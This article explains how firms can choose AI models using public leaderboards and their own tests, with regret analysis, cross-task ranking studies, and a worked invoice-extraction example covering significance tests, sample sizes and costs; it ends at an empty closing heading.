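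| Chosen model | New model | New model's lead | Expected wins per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 43 ± 11 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | −9 ± 13 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 23 ± 11 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 7 ± 11 | 51 |

A firm that had picked Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025 and was still negotiating in February had a good reason to test Gemini 3 Pro as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked no higher than Gemini 3 Pro and cost the same, so a firm that had picked Gemini 3 Pro had no such reason to test the newer model in March.

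The third comparison shows why the margin should not be the only criterion. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5 is larger than chance would explain, but voters would prefer its answer only slightly more often. A better reason to test it is its price per token, which is a fifth of Claude Fable 5's.

A firm does not need to follow the rankings every week. It can save the table it used, with the date, model versions, settings and margins, and check the rankings again shortly before signing a contract. After that, it has more reason to retest when the developer releases a new version of its model or announces the model's withdrawal than when the top of the leaderboard changes.

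## How well a public ranking predicts results on a different task

Even an accurate, stable ranking that is free of manipulation can lead a buyer to the wrong model if it is based on tasks that differ from the buyer's. Researchers measure this risk by ranking models on some tasks and checking how well the ranking predicts results on others. Their conclusions depend partly on whether they compare whole rankings or check only the model a buyer would pick.

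### Simple regret

Most studies compare two rankings with a correlation, which takes every model into account. A buyer deploys only one model, so simple regret is a more useful measure. If a(m) is the accuracy of model m on the target task and m* is the best available model, the simple regret of choosing m is

SR(m) = a(m*) − a(m)

In the invented example below, five models read a firm's invoices with accuracies of 96% (A), 88% (B), 87% (C), 86% (D) and 85% (E).

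| | Leaderboard 1 | Leaderboard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | B, A, C, D, E | A, E, D, C, B |
| Pairs in the right order | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Kendall correlation with the true order | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Simple regret of choosing the top model | 8 points | 0 |

Leaderboard 1 ranks the models in almost the correct order, but a firm that chose its top model would misread 800 more invoices in every 10,000 than it would with the best model. The firm would do better using Leaderboard 2, which puts the best model first even though most of its order is wrong.

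On traffic sign recognition, Kwon and colleagues found that an existing selection method, SWAB, placed three of the true top five models in its own top five, in the right order. But its first choice was 8.7 points less accurate than the best model. Their own method found only one of the true top five, but it was the best model, and the method ranked it first. When they compared six selection methods over 22 tasks, the method with the higher Kendall correlation among the top five picked the worse model in 43% of comparisons, so the correlation was little better than chance at predicting which method would pick the better model.

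Simple regret has limits too. It does not include price, and it depends on a single pick, so one lucky or unlucky choice can change it a lot. A buyer also cannot calculate it in advance, because that would require testing every candidate on the target task. But its average over many tasks shows how risky a selection method is.

### Taking the model with the best average

Kwon and colleagues used results for 43 models on 23 datasets, including ones of cars, flowers, satellite images, tissue samples and handwritten digits. They treated each of 22 of these datasets in turn as a new task with no results. For each one, their baseline chose the model with the lowest average regret on the other datasets.

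Choosing the model with the lowest average regret is the same as choosing the one with the highest average accuracy. A model's average regret is the average of the best accuracies minus its own average accuracy, and the best accuracies are the same for every candidate. The baseline therefore chooses the way a buyer does when taking the top model from an averaged leaderboard.

Its average regret was 5.8 points, but regret varied widely between tasks. It was below 1 point on nine tasks, and the median was about 2.3 points. Three tasks accounted for more than half of the total. The table shows these three and four others, along with results for a second method that gives similar datasets more weight.

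| Target task | Regret, best average | Regret, weighted by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest vehicle (KITTI) | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| Text shown as an image (Rendered SST2) | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Average of all 22 tasks | 5.8 | 4.7 |

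The same regret can be serious on one task and ordinary on another, depending on how much the models differ. Kwon and colleagues therefore also divide regret by the gap between the best model and the weakest one that isn't an outlier. On KITTI, the regret was 97% of that gap, so the model with the best average was close to the worst choice. On the retina scans, it was only 29%, because the models' accuracies varied far more.

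Better averaging could hardly have reduced these losses. The single model with the highest accuracy over all 22 targets had an average regret of 5.5 points, and the baseline already picked that model for 21 of the 22. Getting below 5.5 points would require choosing different models for different tasks.

The average over many datasets was a somewhat better guide than ImageNet, a well-known photograph dataset. Picking the leader on ImageNet alone gave a higher average regret, 7.2 points.

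### Giving similar tests more weight

The weighted method compares the target with each dataset by the kind of image, the meaning of the class names and how fine the distinctions between classes are. It uses only written descriptions and class names, so a buyer would not need labelled images. It picked eight different models across the 22 tasks and reduced the average regret from 5.8 to 4.7 points.

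Most of that improvement came from the retina scans, where the method put almost all the weight on the only other medical dataset, a collection of tissue images. Without the retina task, the average regret was 4.8 points for the weighted method and 5.1 for the plain average, a small difference over 21 tasks.

Weighting datasets by their similarity to the target can also lead to a poor choice. For house numbers in street photographs, the method relied mainly on a dataset of handwritten digits and chose a model that scored 17.5 points below the best one, which the plain average found. When Kwon and colleagues used only the most similar dataset for each target, the average regret was 6.4 points, worse than with the plain average. When they shuffled the weights at random, the regret rose to 9.1 points. A buyer who reweights a leaderboard by intuition could therefore do worse than one who takes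 the average, and even a test that looks very close to the target task should not be the only one used.

### From image classifiers to chat models

The 43 models are image classifiers (versions of OpenCLIP, BLIP and BEiT-3), and many of the 22 tasks are unlike the ones they do well. On the retina scans, which the models sort into five grades of disease, their accuracies varied by about 71 points. Such a wide spread may partly reflect which grade each model tends to give regardless of the scan.

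These losses don't show how much chat models would lose, but chat models have the same underlying problem. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used nine tests to compare 32 downloadable models that answer in text. One test's ranking predicted another's with an average Spearman correlation of 0.60. Depending on the test being predicted, the average ranged from 0.30 for OCRVQA, a reading test, to 0.73 for AI2D. It was 0.68 for DocVQA, which uses scanned documents. Each prediction used only one test, so an average over several would probably predict somewhat better.

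Tests labelled as measuring the same skill can rank models differently. OCRVQA and three other tests all measure reading, but the other three agreed strongly with one another and not with OCRVQA. Tu and colleagues found that two tests tended to rank models alike when their questions were similar, and that similar images mattered less. A test that uses scanned pages may therefore be a poor guide for a firm that also works with scanned pages but asks different kinds of questions about them.

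*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations that an AI agent might face, with 200 questions in each of five domains. It covers 22 models or settings, none of them from the Gemini 4 or GPT-6 families. One can apply Kwon's baseline to these results by treating each domain in turn as the new task. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the best average on the other four domains in every case.

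| Domain | Best model | Best score | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and apps | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 47.0% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| First-person video | Qwen3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 67.0% | 5.5 |
| Games | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Spatial planning | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Robotics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 |

The average regret is 2.4 points. Some of that is probably luck, since the highest of 22 scores on 200 questions tends to be too high. But the regret on a real target task could well be larger, because the five domains share a question format and editors, which makes them more alike than a public leaderboard and a firm's own documents.

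Below the top, some models ranked very differently on web pages and apps than they did overall. Claude Sonnet 5 was 14th overall but fourth in this domain, with 38%, while Kimi K3 was seventh overall but 16th in this domain, with 22%. The 16-point gap on 200 questions is too large to be chance, so a firm automating work in a browser would have been wrong to choose Kimi for its overall rank. The reasoning setting mattered even more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% in this domain with high reasoning and 16% with none.

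Gupta and colleagues also compared their overall ranking with rankings from other tests. The Spearman correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (a text-only test of graduate-level science) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro. They ran only 150 to 250 questions from each test, and the noise probably lowered the correlations. Even so, Qwen3.8 27B, which led on GPQA-Diamond, scored 7.6 points below the best model on AgentVQA.

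A closely matched test predicted results much better. SpatialWorld scores models on what they do in simulated environments, and its ranking of 12 models on physical tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with results on the spatial planning questions in AgentVQA. The correlation was weaker for the other AgentVQA domains. This suggests that a test of nearly the same job as the buyer's may be a useful guide, even if it uses a simpler format.

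### Evidence from text models

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked whether tests of common sense predict results on tasks that require it. They ranked 23 text models on widely used tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and then on eight other tasks, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a person falsely believes.

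A model's rank on a common-sense test differed from its rank on one of these tasks by an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places when models were ranked by accuracy, and by 6.4 to 7.3 places when they were ranked by macro-F1, which gives every answer category equal weight. Shuffling the 23 models at random would give an average difference of about 7.7 places, so the tests predicted rankings on the tasks only slightly better than chance. The top three models on a test and the top three on a task typically had one model in common or none.

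These averages somewhat understate how well the tests predict results. The eight tasks have between 31 and about 200 examples each, so chance alone would move many models several places in the rankings. The tests also predicted some tasks well. WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task.

Tests and tasks with a shared theme, such as social reasoning, agreed less on average than those with different themes, so it would have been hard to guess which tests would predict which tasks. Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of four tests, but none predicted the tasks reliably better than the originals. WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, had a correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task. Vision-language tests may behave differently, but a buyer should not assume that a revised test will predict the target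 task better.

### Documents, medical images and industrial inspection

The closest study to the invoice example is *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), from the insurer John Hancock. It tested eleven systems on extracting fields from 750 synthetic bank cheques. GPT-5 led the commercial models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on one field, the date. A firm that needs dates could miss this if it looked only at an average over all fields.

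After training on 3,000 sample cheques, the best downloadable models beat every commercial one, with F1 scores above 0.98. Public leaderboards mostly rank models as their developers released them, so they would not have shown the best option. But cheques from one template are an easy case for such training, and the gain would probably be smaller on invoices from hundreds of suppliers.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) found that model rankings changed with the type of task. It tested nine models on tasks involving video, documents and images, or code, and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Each group had a different leader. MiMo V2 Omni ranked first on code, eighth on documents and images, and joint fifth overall. Kimi K2.5 ranked joint third on video and last on documents and images. GPT 5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by only two of the 22 document and image tasks. Its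 lead over Kimi K2.5 is more convincing, since GPT 5.4 solved 12 of those tasks and Kimi K2.5 solved two.

In medicine, ranks can change even between questions about the same kind of scan. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) gives these accuracies for six commercial models on CT scans:

| Model | Recognising and locating organs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70%, 1st | 52%, 4th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67%, 2nd | 71%, 1st |
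| GPT-4o | 50%, 3rd | 67%, 2nd |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47%, 4th | 46%, joint 5th |
| Grok-3 | 44%, 5th | 58%, 3rd |
| o1 | 35%, 6th | 46%, joint 5th |

A hospital that chose o3 because it was best at identifying organs would have had a model that scored 19 points below the best one on diagnosis. These models are now old, but the example shows that "CT scans" is too broad a description of a target task.

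In industrial inspection, a model that scores well on public images can score poorly on a firm's own. Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on part of MVTec AD, a public set of product photographs, and on ultrasound scans of electronic parts from Bosch. They used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed defects more than false alarms. Gemini scored 0.99 on the public photographs and 0.37 on the scans.

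Only 32 of the 263 scans showed a defect, and a system that called every part defective would have scored 0.41. Gemini was therefore of no practical use on them. A small classifier trained on the firm's own scans reached 0.82, so the defects were detectable. When the researchers wrote more detailed instructions with Bosch's engineers, Gemini's score fell to 0.31. The study tested only one chat model, so its results don't show which would have been best, and newer ones may do better. *InspectVLM* (2025) similarly found that conventional models trained for a single inspection task beat a general vision-language model at it. A buyer who considers only the models on a vision-language leaderboard would miss these specialized models.

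### The case for a general ranking

Despite these reversals, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *BenchScope* (2026) examined 4,576 text models on a public leaderboard's six tests and estimated that the tests provided only about 1.7 independent signals. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. If six tests mostly measure one general ability, a seventh task will probably depend on it too, so the leaderboard will help predict the result.

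Model size accounts for some of this. *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (2025) gives scores for Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on seven tests, most of them medical. On all seven, the larger models scored higher. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested 45 models on vaguely worded questions from users. Models with at least 30 billion parameters averaged 0.30, those with 8 to 14 billion averaged 0.15, and those with 4 billion or fewer averaged 0.09.

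General strength can even be a better guide than specialist training. On images from the Korean medical licensing exam, *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) reports 83.7% for the best general model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, and 66.1% for the best medical one, Lingshu-32B. Medical training had improved Lingshu by only 3.1 points over the older Qwen model it started from. A hospital choosing from a general ranking would have done much better than one considering only medical models.

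Two other medical studies found mostly the same pattern. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) tested 33 models on explaining medical images to lay readers. One of the six medical models ranked in the top three, but the other five were in the lower half. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), the general model InternVL3.5-14B had the highest average on CT and MRI questions, although the medical model MedGemma did better on open-ended questions about disease.

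The general ability is weaker or less uniform in some areas. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) tried to predict models' scores on each of 12 tests of physical and spatial skills from their scores on the other 11, and the predictions were substantially more accurate for some tests than for others. Arena rankings may also carry some general information. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its ranking of text models in European languages with LMArena's, and the two agreed on the order of eight of the ten pairs of models. With only five models, agreement at least that good would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

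Kwon and colleagues compared models on 22 tasks. The model with the best average score trailed the best model on each task by an average of 23% of the gap between the best model and the weakest ordinary one. It was therefore usually a good choice, though it failed badly on KITTI.

### Why the correlation weakens among the leaders

A high correlation over a whole leaderboard comes largely from the gaps between strong and weak models, but a buyer is usually choosing among a few strong ones. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used results from OpenCompass's software to study the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench. Within each group, they compared the models' rankings on each skill MMBench tests with their rankings on the others. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the bottom 50, but the correlations were noticeably lower among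 the top 50.

Their explanation is that weak models lack basic abilities, so an improvement tends to raise all their scores, while strong models have the basics and differ in more specialised skills. This is plausible, but noise may also contribute, because strong models' scores on an easy test are close together. Oh's finding that more comparisons fail among the top ten models than among the top 60 fits either explanation.

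In a more extreme example, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares rankings of models that detect a partly collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each based on a different set of reference labels. Two of these rankings had a correlation of 0.80 across all models but only 0.21 across the vision-language models fine-tuned for X-rays. The second figure has an uncertainty margin of 0.22, but the drop is large.

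A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score on any test is the sum of its general ability and a separate strength at that test. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the separate strengths have one of 5 points. The correlation between two tests is then

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

Among the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. If their task-specific strengths still have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between scores on the two tasks falls to 2.5² / (2.5² + 5²) = 0.2. The tests measure the same things as before, but the leading models differ mainly in strengths that do not carry over from one task to the other.

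If both parts of the score follow a bell curve, the same assumptions also give the chance that the model ahead on a leaderboard is ahead on the target task. The last column uses the average correlation between single tests that Tu and colleagues found, with the same overall spread of scores.

| Lead on the leaderboard | Chance of leading on the target task, correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
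| 1.5 points | 55% | 53% |
| 4 points | 63% | 58% |
| 10 points | 80% | 68% |
| 20 points | 95% | 83% |

The top two models in OpenCompass's September 2025 table were 1.5 points apart. On these assumptions, the leader would be only slightly more likely than the runner-up to be better at the buyer's task. A lead of 20 points is much stronger evidence, but at a correlation of 0.6, the lower-ranked model would still be better at the buyer's task about one time in six. If 30 models were that far behind the leader, about five of them, on average, would beat it on that task.

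## How to choose a model for a particular task

A buyer can use public rankings to find a few promising models, then test them on its own images. The table shows how a firm that wants to extract the total from each supplier invoice could do this, and what a leaderboard contributes to each step.

| Step | What the firm does | What a leaderboard contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the errors | Decides how much worse a wrong total is than a missing one | Very little, since most boards count all errors equally |
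| Set limits | Fixes the highest acceptable cost and delay, where the data may go and which licences it accepts | Prices and input limits |
| Shortlist | Picks three to five models | Scores for reading text and documents |
| Test | Runs them on 300 of its own invoices | Published scores that help to show whether a model is running properly |
| Run a trial | Uses the best model alongside its staff for a month | Nothing |
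| Fix the version | Records the exact model and settings | The version and settings behind the public score |
| Retest | Repeats the test on a schedule | New models to add |

### Errors and limits

A model can return a wrong total, which the firm may then pay, or no total, which a clerk then has to type in. Plain accuracy counts both simply as errors, so the firm should count them separately. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends choosing a measure that reflects what the organisation values. How much error is acceptable also depends on the use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which describes a pilot with 17 organisations that deploy AI applications, gives the example of a clinic, which can tolerate less error than a customer service chatbot.

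The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. In the cheque study by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 led the commercial systems on F1, but GPT-4.1 got every field right on 45% of cheques, compared with 42% for GPT-5. A firm whose staff must reopen any cheque with a mistake should prefer the model with more fully correct cheques. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on dates because it returned every string that looked like a date, which gave 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. A simple check on the output could catch many such errors.

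Cost, speed and privacy requirements can rule out most models before any testing. Patel and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that processes 100,000 documents a month and cannot send them to an outside service. It needs 95% of results within five seconds, an F1 score of at least 0.85, and output that its software can read at least 99% of the time. The privacy requirement rules out every commercial service. The two most accurate downloadable models are too slow on the inexpensive server in the example, and a third model produces unreadable output too often. Only SmolVLM2-2.2B remains, and it would cost $23,800 in the first year.

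Patel and colleagues say that without the privacy rule, text-recognition software combined with GPT-4.1 would be the best choice, at $11,600. However, they estimate that 5% of its results would take longer than 25 seconds, so the firm would also have to relax its time limit. At 5,000 documents a month, that system would cost about $8,200 a year, of which only $180 would be usage charges. For small firms, the cost of setting up a system therefore matters more than the token prices on a leaderboard.

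A model that meets the limits for one kind of document may not meet them for another. After training on insurance forms with 36 fields, SmolVLM2-2.2B produced usable output for only 32% of them.

### The shortlist

The firm should shortlist models that score well on the tests closest to its task, such as OCRBench and Arena's Document board, and add one or two with high overall averages, since neither kind of score is reliable alone. Oh found that leads among top models are often fragile, so it makes little sense to shortlist the first-place model and exclude the second.

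At least one candidate should be cheap, since costs varied far more than scores in Artificial Analysis' VIALS-AA results. If the firm already uses other software to read invoices, the test should include that software too.

Few public results come from questions that developers have never seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme that began in July 2026, tests volunteered vision-language models on hidden data. Its initial tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so its results are more useful for choosing a model for laboratory work than for accounting.

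### Testing two models on 300 invoices

The firm draws 300 invoices at random from the past year, and its staff write down the correct totals. Two shortlisted models, A and B, then extract the total from each invoice. A model's total counts as correct only if it matches the staff's to the cent.

| | B right | B wrong or missing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 252 | 21 | 273 |
| A wrong or missing | 12 | 15 | 27 |
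| All | 264 | 36 | 300 |

Model A gets 91% of the invoices right and model B gets 88%. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the firm can use McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same invoices. The test counts only the invoices that exactly one model got right, here 21 for A and 12 for B. It leaves out the other 267 because the models were either both right or both wrong on them.

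If the models were equally good, each of those 33 invoices would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(33,21) + C(33,22) + … + C(33,33)] / 2³³ ≈ 0.16

where C(33,k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices out of 33. Two equally good models would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in six. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is 0.05. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.7 to 6.7 points.

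A much smaller test can be conclusive if the gap is large. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A new method gets eight right that the old one got wrong and fails only one that the old one got right, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

A p of 0.16 doesn't show that A and B are equally good. If they cost the same and their errors do equal harm, the firm should still choose A, because it is more likely to be the better model. But this test doesn't justify paying much extra for A.

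### How many invoices are enough

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap. It is equivalent to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (u − d²) / d²

In this formula, d is the gap and u is the share of items that exactly one model gets right. The two constants set a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, so the test would detect a real gap of size d four times out of five. For the invoices, d is 0.03 and u is 33/300, or 0.11, so N is about 950. With 300 invoices, the power is about 35%.

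The next table keeps u at 0.11 and varies the gap.

| True gap | Invoices needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,600 |
| 2 points | 2,150 |
| 3 points | 950 |
| 5 points | 340 |
| 10 points | 80 |

A test of 300 invoices can rule out clearly weaker models but will often fail to show which of two good ones is better. Public tests have the same problem. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a text test with 12,032 questions, were too small to detect with 80% power.

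The firm should be careful with standard sample-size calculators. Kotawala shows that three common methods, designed for separate samples, give half the correct sample size when users apply a familiar adjustment for testing both models on the same items. For this firm, they would suggest about 470 invoices.

If the firm tests 650 more invoices, its staff need to check only those on which the two models return different totals. When the totals match, the models are both right or both wrong, so the invoice does not affect the comparison. The models disagreed on at most 48 of the first 300 invoices (16%). At that rate, staff would need to check only about 100 of the next 650, though they would still need a random sample to estimate how often each model is right.

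Ideally, the firm should decide the final number of invoices in advance. If it checks the result after 300 and continues only because that result was inconclusive, it has two chances to find a difference that isn't real and should use a stricter significance threshold.

These calculations also assume that the invoices are independent, but invoices from one supplier usually share a layout. Suppose 30 suppliers each provide ten of the 300 invoices, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.1 within each supplier. The test is then about as informative as one with 158 independent invoices, since 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) is 158. When Kotawala allowed for similar questions within each MMLU-Pro subject, the number of undetectable gaps rose from four to six out of nine. Adding invoices from new suppliers would help the firm more than adding invoices from the same ones.

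### When errors cost different amounts

Suppose the firm now sorts the models' errors by type. Of A's 27 errors, 20 were wrong totals and seven were missing totals. Of B's 36 errors, five were wrong totals and 31 were missing totals. Suppose also that A costs 4 cents per invoice and B costs 1 cent. The table shows the estimated cost of processing 10,000 invoices, including usage charges and errors.

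| Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for every error | $4,900 | $6,100 |
| 50 cents for every error | $850 | $700 |
| $20 for a wrong total, $2 for a missing one | $14,200 | $5,500 |

A makes 300 fewer errors than B per 10,000 invoices but costs $300 more to run. If all errors cost the same, A is therefore cheaper overall only when each error costs more than $1. At $5 per error, A is easily worth its higher price, but if staff can fix any error for 50 cents, B is cheaper.

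In the last row, B is far cheaper even though it gets fewer totals right. Leaving usage charges aside, B is the better choice whenever a wrong total costs more than 1.6 times as much as a missing one. A sample of 300 invoices is too small to settle which model is right more often, but B's lower number of wrong totals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the models never returned wrong totals for the same invoice, a split of 20 to 5 gives a p-value of about 0.004.

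The firm's estimates of these costs may well be less reliable than the test. The firm can try a range of plausible values, and if B is the better choice throughout that range, a more exact estimate would not change the decision.

### Samples that are too easy

Staff who gather test images in a hurry tend to pick clean files that are easy to find. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three public sets of documents, and four of the results follow.

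| Model | Clean invoices | Scanned invoices | Scanned receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 96.3% | 86.9% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96.0% | 88.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

The first two models are practically equal on clean invoices but 34 points apart on scanned receipts. Reading ability may not explain the whole gap, because the smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 58.1% on the receipts, ahead of GPT-5 Mini. The prompt or the answer format may have played a part. Even so, a firm that receives photographs and poor scans would learn little about a model's performance on them from a test on clean files.

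A test can also be too easy because its images resemble those used to train a model. After Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on synthetic cheques, its F1 was 0.98 on new cheques of the same kind but 0.59 on 400 Indian ones. It gave the date "06/05/2024" for every Indian cheque, and all the training cheques were from 2024. A firm that trains a model should therefore test it on documents with suppliers and dates that were not in the training data.

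### Too few rare cases

Suppose 1% of the firm's invoices are credit notes, where the total is owed to the firm. A random sample of 50 invoices has a 61% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 will contain about three. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 items for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. These sample sizes are reasonable for finding common failures, but not for finding rare ones or ranking models that perform similarly.

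Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives in its example. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

The firm can collect 50 credit notes and report their results separately instead of enlarging the whole sample. To estimate overall accuracy, it weights each group by its share of the firm's actual documents. If a model gets 92% of ordinary invoices right and 60% of credit notes, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 60%, or 91.7%. The weakness on credit notes barely changes this average, but the separate result shows it, so the firm might send all credit notes to a clerk.

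### Prompts and image size

Firms often write a prompt while testing one model and then reuse it for the others, which gives the first model an advantage. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every model by the same rule but allows different prompts when the aim is to learn what each model can do. A firm could spend the same amount of time improving each model's prompt. Better prompts may not help much, though. When Patel and colleagues tried five changes to fix GPT-4.1's errors on dates, accuracy rose only from about 79% to 81%.

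Invoices used to improve a prompt should not count towards the final result. NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 300 invoices, that split would leave the firm only 60 to 90 for the test, barely enough to detect a gap of ten points. NAAIMES adds that the number of items matters more than the percentage. The firm would do better to tune on 50 other invoices and keep all 300 for the comparison.

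Image size can also affect models differently, because the software around a model may shrink a large image without warning. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If the software limits images to 1 million pixels, a line of 8-point type shrinks from about 33 pixels high to 11. The tests with shrunken images showed that this can make a model read much less accurately. The firm should check the size of the image that reaches each model, and try sending the part of the page with the total as a separate, larger image.

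Other software in the system can matter as much as the model. When Berghaus and colleagues converted clean invoices to text before giving them to the models, all eight models scored between 84% and 86%. Without this step, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 11 points higher, while the small Gemma 3 4B scored 39 points lower. The firm should therefore test the complete system it plans to use.

### An unchecked judge model

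A simple rule can check an invoice total, but a firm that also wants a description of the goods may need a judge model to score it, since many wordings can be right. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that such judges are necessary but need to be calibrated against human judgment.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still mislead the firm. Errors on only 3% of answers can be enough if most of them favour the same model. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, false findings of a difference were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

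Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human judgements to estimate the judge's bias. Suppose a judge gives A a lead of 5 points over 2,000 descriptions, and staff also grade 200 of them. On those 200, A leads by 6 points in the judge's grades but only 2 in the staff's, so the judge overstates the lead by 4. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts those 4 points from the full lead of 5, leaving 1. The method also widens the margin of error to allow for the small human sample. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human judgements, but a firm comparing closely matched models would need far more.

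### The best of many candidates

Testing more models raises the chance of including the best one, but it also raises the chance that the top score is partly due to luck. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors overlap as much as those of A and B, the highest score on 300 invoices will be about 2 points too high on average. On 50 invoices, it will be between 4 and 5 points too high.

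Testing each model with several prompts multiplies the number of candidates. Arawjo gives the example of a developer who tests eight models with five prompts each on 30 items. These 40 combinations make 780 pairs, so even if all the combinations were equally good, as many as 39 pairs could appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

A stricter threshold reduces such errors but requires more data. If the firm compared five models in all ten possible pairs and divided the threshold by ten, it would need about 1,600 invoices to detect the 3-point gap, instead of 950. It could use fewer invoices by dropping clearly weak models after the first test and comparing the remaining two or three on new invoices.

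### The trial and the fixed version

In the trial, the firm runs the chosen model on incoming invoices for a month while its staff continue to enter the totals themselves. The firm can check the model against their entries at almost no extra cost, but it should review any disagreements because some of the errors will be the staff's. If the firm runs both A and B, the trial can also supply the extra invoices needed to compare them. The trial also shows delays at busy times and the real cost per invoice, which a test on stored files may not.

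Before relying on the model, the firm should keep constant everything that could change the results. Patel and colleagues, for example, used the dated version gpt-5-2025-08-07 instead of a general name. NAAIMES also recommends recording the provider, the prompt and the settings, because two providers can run the same model with different limits or numerical precision. A provider can also make mistakes in running a model. The firm can check for this by running part of a public test and comparing the result with the published score.

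Providers withdraw old models, so a fixed version will eventually become unavailable. The firm should keep the prompt and results for its second choice so that it has a tested replacement.

### Retesting

The firm could rerun the model on its 300 invoices every three months, and whenever the provider, model version, prompt or scanning software changes. McNemar's test can also compare the new results with the old ones. If 12 invoices have gone from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, p is about 0.04, and the firm should investigate.

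NAAIMES warns that results can vary between runs even when a model's randomness setting is zero. The firm should therefore run the test twice on the first day and count how many answers change, so that it knows how much variation is normal.

Staff cannot find problems with new suppliers or layouts by testing on the old invoices, so they should also check a random sample of recent ones. With 100 invoices a month and an accuracy of 91%, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points. The firm could notice a serious failure from one month's sample, but it would have to combine several months to detect a gradual decline.

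There is little official guidance on how often to check a deployed model. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of AI systems after deployment, using three workshops and published research, and reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods. Checking every three months is a reasonable starting point for invoices, but a firm that pays large sums automatically should check more often.

### When a public ranking is enough

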